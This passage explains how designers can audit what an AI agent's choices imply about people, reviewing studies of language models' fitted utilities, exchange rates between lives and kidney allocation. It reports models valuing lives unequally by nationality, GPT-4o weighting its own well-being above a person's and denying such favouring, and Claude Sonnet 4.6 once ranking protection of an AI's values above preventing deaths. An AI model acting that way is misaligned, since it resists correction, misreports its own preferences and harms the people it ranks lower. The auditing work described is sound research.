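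Wang and Shah's rule usually chooses the patient with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is larger. In one version, it chooses that patient with probability ½ + *g*/(2(1 + *g*)), where *g* is the gap. The agent then picks Ben 94% of the time if the lenient nurse sees him and 10% of the time if the strict nurse does, or about 52% on average. This is only slightly better than guessing, but the rule always beats guessing, however the nurses use the scale. With more assessors, the agent can keep this guarantee by pairing them up, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote. Comparing average or median scores doesn't guarantee it.

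This is a good reason to keep the scores when independent assessors rate the same kind of need, but a weaker reason to ask people to rate their own welfare. Wang and Shah assume that each item has one true value and that raters are assigned at random. But Ann and Ben may really gain different amounts from the same treatment, and Ann cannot swap places with Ben to rate his gain. Wang and Shah also exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their rankings and rankings are often easier to give. An ordinal question may therefore still be better for short surveys.

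### Rough comparisons between people

None of these questions puts everyone's welfare on an exact common scale, but an agent may not need one. Pivato proposes comparing people's welfare only when the comparison is clear. For example, if Zara is safe and healthy while Juan is suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is clearly better off. If their circumstances are similar, the agent can leave their welfare unranked.

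Pivato defends this by pointing out that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. Someone can remember being happier at university than at school, or decide whether to have therapy that will change what they want. If people can compare their past and future selves, they can probably compare some other people too. An agent choosing between treatments for depression has to make such comparisons, because the treatments may leave the patient with different preferences.

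The utilitarian version of this approach is similar to Sen's partial comparability. The agent considers every utility scale that fits the clear comparisons, and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher average on all of them. Suppose the agent accepts only that a unit on Cal's scale is worth between one third and three units on Ann's and Ben's. This settles both original bus cases. But if a new timetable would give Ann and Ben 0.3 each and take 0.4 from Cal, the answer depends on whether Cal's unit is worth more than 1.5 of theirs, so the agent has no ranking.

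Pivato allows two explanations for such a gap. One is that a true comparison exists but nobody knows it, so the agent could look for more evidence about how the timetable would affect Cal. The other is that there is no fact about who gains more. In that case, asking Cal more questions cannot settle the matter, and the designer needs another way to choose, such as a fair lottery.

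## Checking what an AI model's choices imply about people

A designer may train an agent on rankings alone, or use a language model that nobody trained for ethical decisions. In both cases no one has given the agent a utility for each person, but its choices still favor some people over others. The designer can test those choices without knowing how the agent arrives at them.

### Checks that need only order

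The simplest check applies the Pareto principle. If one timetable gets Ann, Ben and Cal home sooner than another and costs them nothing extra, the agent should always pick it. An agent that fails this check is making a mistake, regardless of how, or whether, people's utilities can be compared.

Other checks compare the agent's answers with each other. The designer can reverse the order of the options or reword the question and see whether the choice changes. To look for a cycle, the designer asks about every pair among three options. For example, if an agent decides which patient a nurse visits first, the designer could ask about each pair of patients 20 times, ten times in each order.

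| Pair | More common choice |
|---|---|
| Ann or Ben | Ann, 17 of 20 |
| Ben or Cal | Ben, 16 of 20 |
| Cal or Ann | Cal, 14 of 20 |

These answers form a cycle, but the last result could be luck. An agent that chose between Cal and Ann at random would pick Cal at least 14 times about 6% of the time, so the designer should ask about that pair again. If Cal wins 70 times out of 100, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and no ranking of the three patients fits the agent's choices. With many options, the designer can sample sets of three and count the cycles. An agent that picked a random winner for each pair would produce a cycle in about a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

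These checks detect inconsistency, not injustice. An agent that always put men before women could pass all of them.

### From choices to numbers

Choices can also imply how much worse one harm is than another, even if nobody specified the ratio. Suppose an agent recommends treatment whenever the chance of illness is at least 10%. If this threshold minimises expected harm, then 0.9 times the harm of treating a healthy person equals 0.1 times the harm of missing a sick one. The threshold therefore implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) estimates such ratios from outside the agent, using how its two error rates change around the threshold. The method worked on 20 simulated agents with known ratios, but it assumes that the threshold is the best one for some set of values. If an engineer chose 10% because it was a round number, the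 ratio describes the agent's decisions but not what anyone believes about the harms.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to do this for language models. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and got each question ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* is Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ)/√(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As in the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices usually imply a larger gap between the outcomes' average utilities.

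Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices on about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs. These utilities predicted its choices on other pairs 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three contained a cycle.

To find exchange rates between groups of people, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to each group's utilities. As an invented example, suppose the curve is 0.5 ln(*N*) + 1 for group P and 0.5 ln(*N*) + 0.3 for group Q.

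1. Saving one person from P has a utility of 1, because ln(1) is 0.
2. Saving *N* people from Q has the same utility when 0.5 ln(*N*) + 0.3 = 1.
3. This gives ln(*N*) = 1.4, so *N* is about 4.

The agent's choices then imply that one life from P is worth about four from Q. If the gap between the curves were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the rate would be about six, so a small error in the utilities can cause a large error in the rate.

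This calculation uses utilities, but the exchange rate depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes. The rate is the number *N* at which the agent switches from saving one person from P to saving *N* people from Q, and any increasing transformation of the utilities leaves that number unchanged. A ranking that covers enough different numbers of people therefore implies an exchange rate. The designer can check the rate directly by asking the agent to choose between one person from P and three, four or five from Q.

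Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, summarises the same results as valuing Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones. GPT-4o's choices also gave its own well-being more weight than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

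### How much depends on the question

Critics reply that the format created the preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint. The model chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method can detect indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, then swapped the order, it picked option A both times. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that models express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as an even split, which made the utilities fit better.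 If they are right, a model that was indifferent between nationalities would have shown exchange rates close to one.

The two results are compatible, since a model that declines to choose when given a neutral option may still lean one way when forced to choose. Which result matters more depends on the agent's job. If a neutral answer would lead to a fair lottery or a human decision, Khan and colleagues' test is closer to real use.

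*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that a neutral option can also separate strong preferences from weak ones. The study asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed the answers "equal" and "depends". Models gave these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A ranking based only on the remaining answers often matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than one based on forced answers. For one version of Llama 3.1, the correlation with its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined so often that the correlation disappeared.

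The wording and format of questions can also affect a model's answers, though studies disagree about how much. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities in seven languages, with different labels for the options, and when the questions followed long stretches of unrelated computer code. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of a survey's answer scale could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

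The most relevant test for a designer is to change the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices about 50 outcomes in five settings. Four settings involved writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and the fifth specified no task. Overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other settings.

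Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate for a typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. They calculate the rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero. Unlike a switching point, this ratio depends on more than the order of preferences, and it can become very large when one of the utilities is close to zero. The changes in rank are therefore stronger evidence that the setting matters.

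Even a stable answer may not reflect how much a model values a life. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model interprets each outcome as news, in light of its assumptions about the world. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. Similarly, news that ten people in a poor country survived an illness might suggest that the country's hospitals had improved, so a preference for that news would not show that the model valued those ten lives more.

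### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that one ranking, with some noise, can predict most of a model's choices, but not that the model has values or acts on them. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first alphabetically would produce no cycles and fit a single ranking almost perfectly.

Mazeika and colleagues report further results that such a program could not match. More capable models ranked lotteries more consistently with expected utility, which is what allows cardinal utilities to be derived from a ranking of lotteries. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical tools could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, although information can be present inside a model without affecting what it does.

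Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices affect its behaviour in other tasks. Across seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, the utilities predicted an average of 94% of new choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, and the model had ranked that outcome either high or low. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing the prompts.

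| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore vary the quality of their writing, but they did not write better for outcomes they had ranked highly. This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general goals. It is weaker evidence about an agent that allocates kidneys or food, because that agent's job is to make the kind of choice the test presents. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences.

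### Language models choosing kidney recipients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) compared models with people on which of two patients should get a kidney. Nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025, answered questions from earlier surveys, including the pairs of patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study.

The models usually agreed with people when one patient was better on every feature, and when the patients differed only in age or drinking. When features conflicted, they often disagreed with people about which should prevail. People tended to put youth above light drinking, while many models did the reverse. People made exceptions, sometimes choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter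 drinker. These four models in effect followed a strict priority order that nobody had programmed.

On pairs that divide people, most models sometimes favoured the patient whom the majority rejected. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time already spent waiting. Their answers also varied much less. In one set of 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models departed from their own usual choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time. One could object that repeated answers from a single model should not vary as much as answers from many people, but Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may advise on every case. It could then leave a minority with no influence, as the averaged weights in the Moral Machine system could.

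When the researchers added a coin-toss option, people used it across most of the questions, but the models rarely did. Alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" made little difference. GPT-4o seldom declined to choose between patients, although it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries in Khan and colleagues' study. An agent given a neutral option therefore may not use it when people would.

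Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested how well the models predicted ten more decisions from each person.

| Model | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With coin toss, before | With coin toss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
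| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree trained only on these answers | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Training moved the models' preferences about drinking and dependants closer to people's. It also taught them to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. A simple decision tree predicted people's choices about as well as the best language model, so a designer who wants to copy survey choices may not need a language model.

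### When nobody chose the rate

Suppose a designer finds that an agent trained only on rankings saves one person from group P rather than three from group Q. Even without utilities, the agent is trading people off against each other, at a rate nobody chose. The designer should first repeat the test in the setting where the agent will work, since the rate may differ there. If the rate changes with irrelevant wording, the agent has no settled policy, and correcting its average rate would not give it one.

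If the difference between two groups, P and Q, should not count, as with nationality, the designer can test for equal treatment using only the agent's rankings. The agent chooses between saving two people from P and three from Q, and then between three from P and two from Q. An agent that treats the groups equally and wants to save more people saves the three both times. One that values each person from P four times as much as each person from Q picks P both times. The designer can detect smaller biases by using closer numbers, such as ten and eleven. Hiding nationality from the agent may help, but names or addresses can still reveal it, so the designer should repeat the test afterwards.

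Other differences may legitimately count, such as how many years a patient would gain. No consistency test can determine how many extra years should outweigh a longer wait, so someone has to choose a rate or an acceptable range and defend it. The rate the agent learned has no special authority, because it reflects how the agent ranks outcomes and doesn't measure how much anyone would gain from them.

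The designer can then put the chosen trade-off in an explicit rule outside the model, such as the lung allocation points, or retrain the model. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority on new questions from 73% to 91%. Another language model played the citizens, six for each question, so the study doesn't show whether real citizens would endorse the retrained model's choices.
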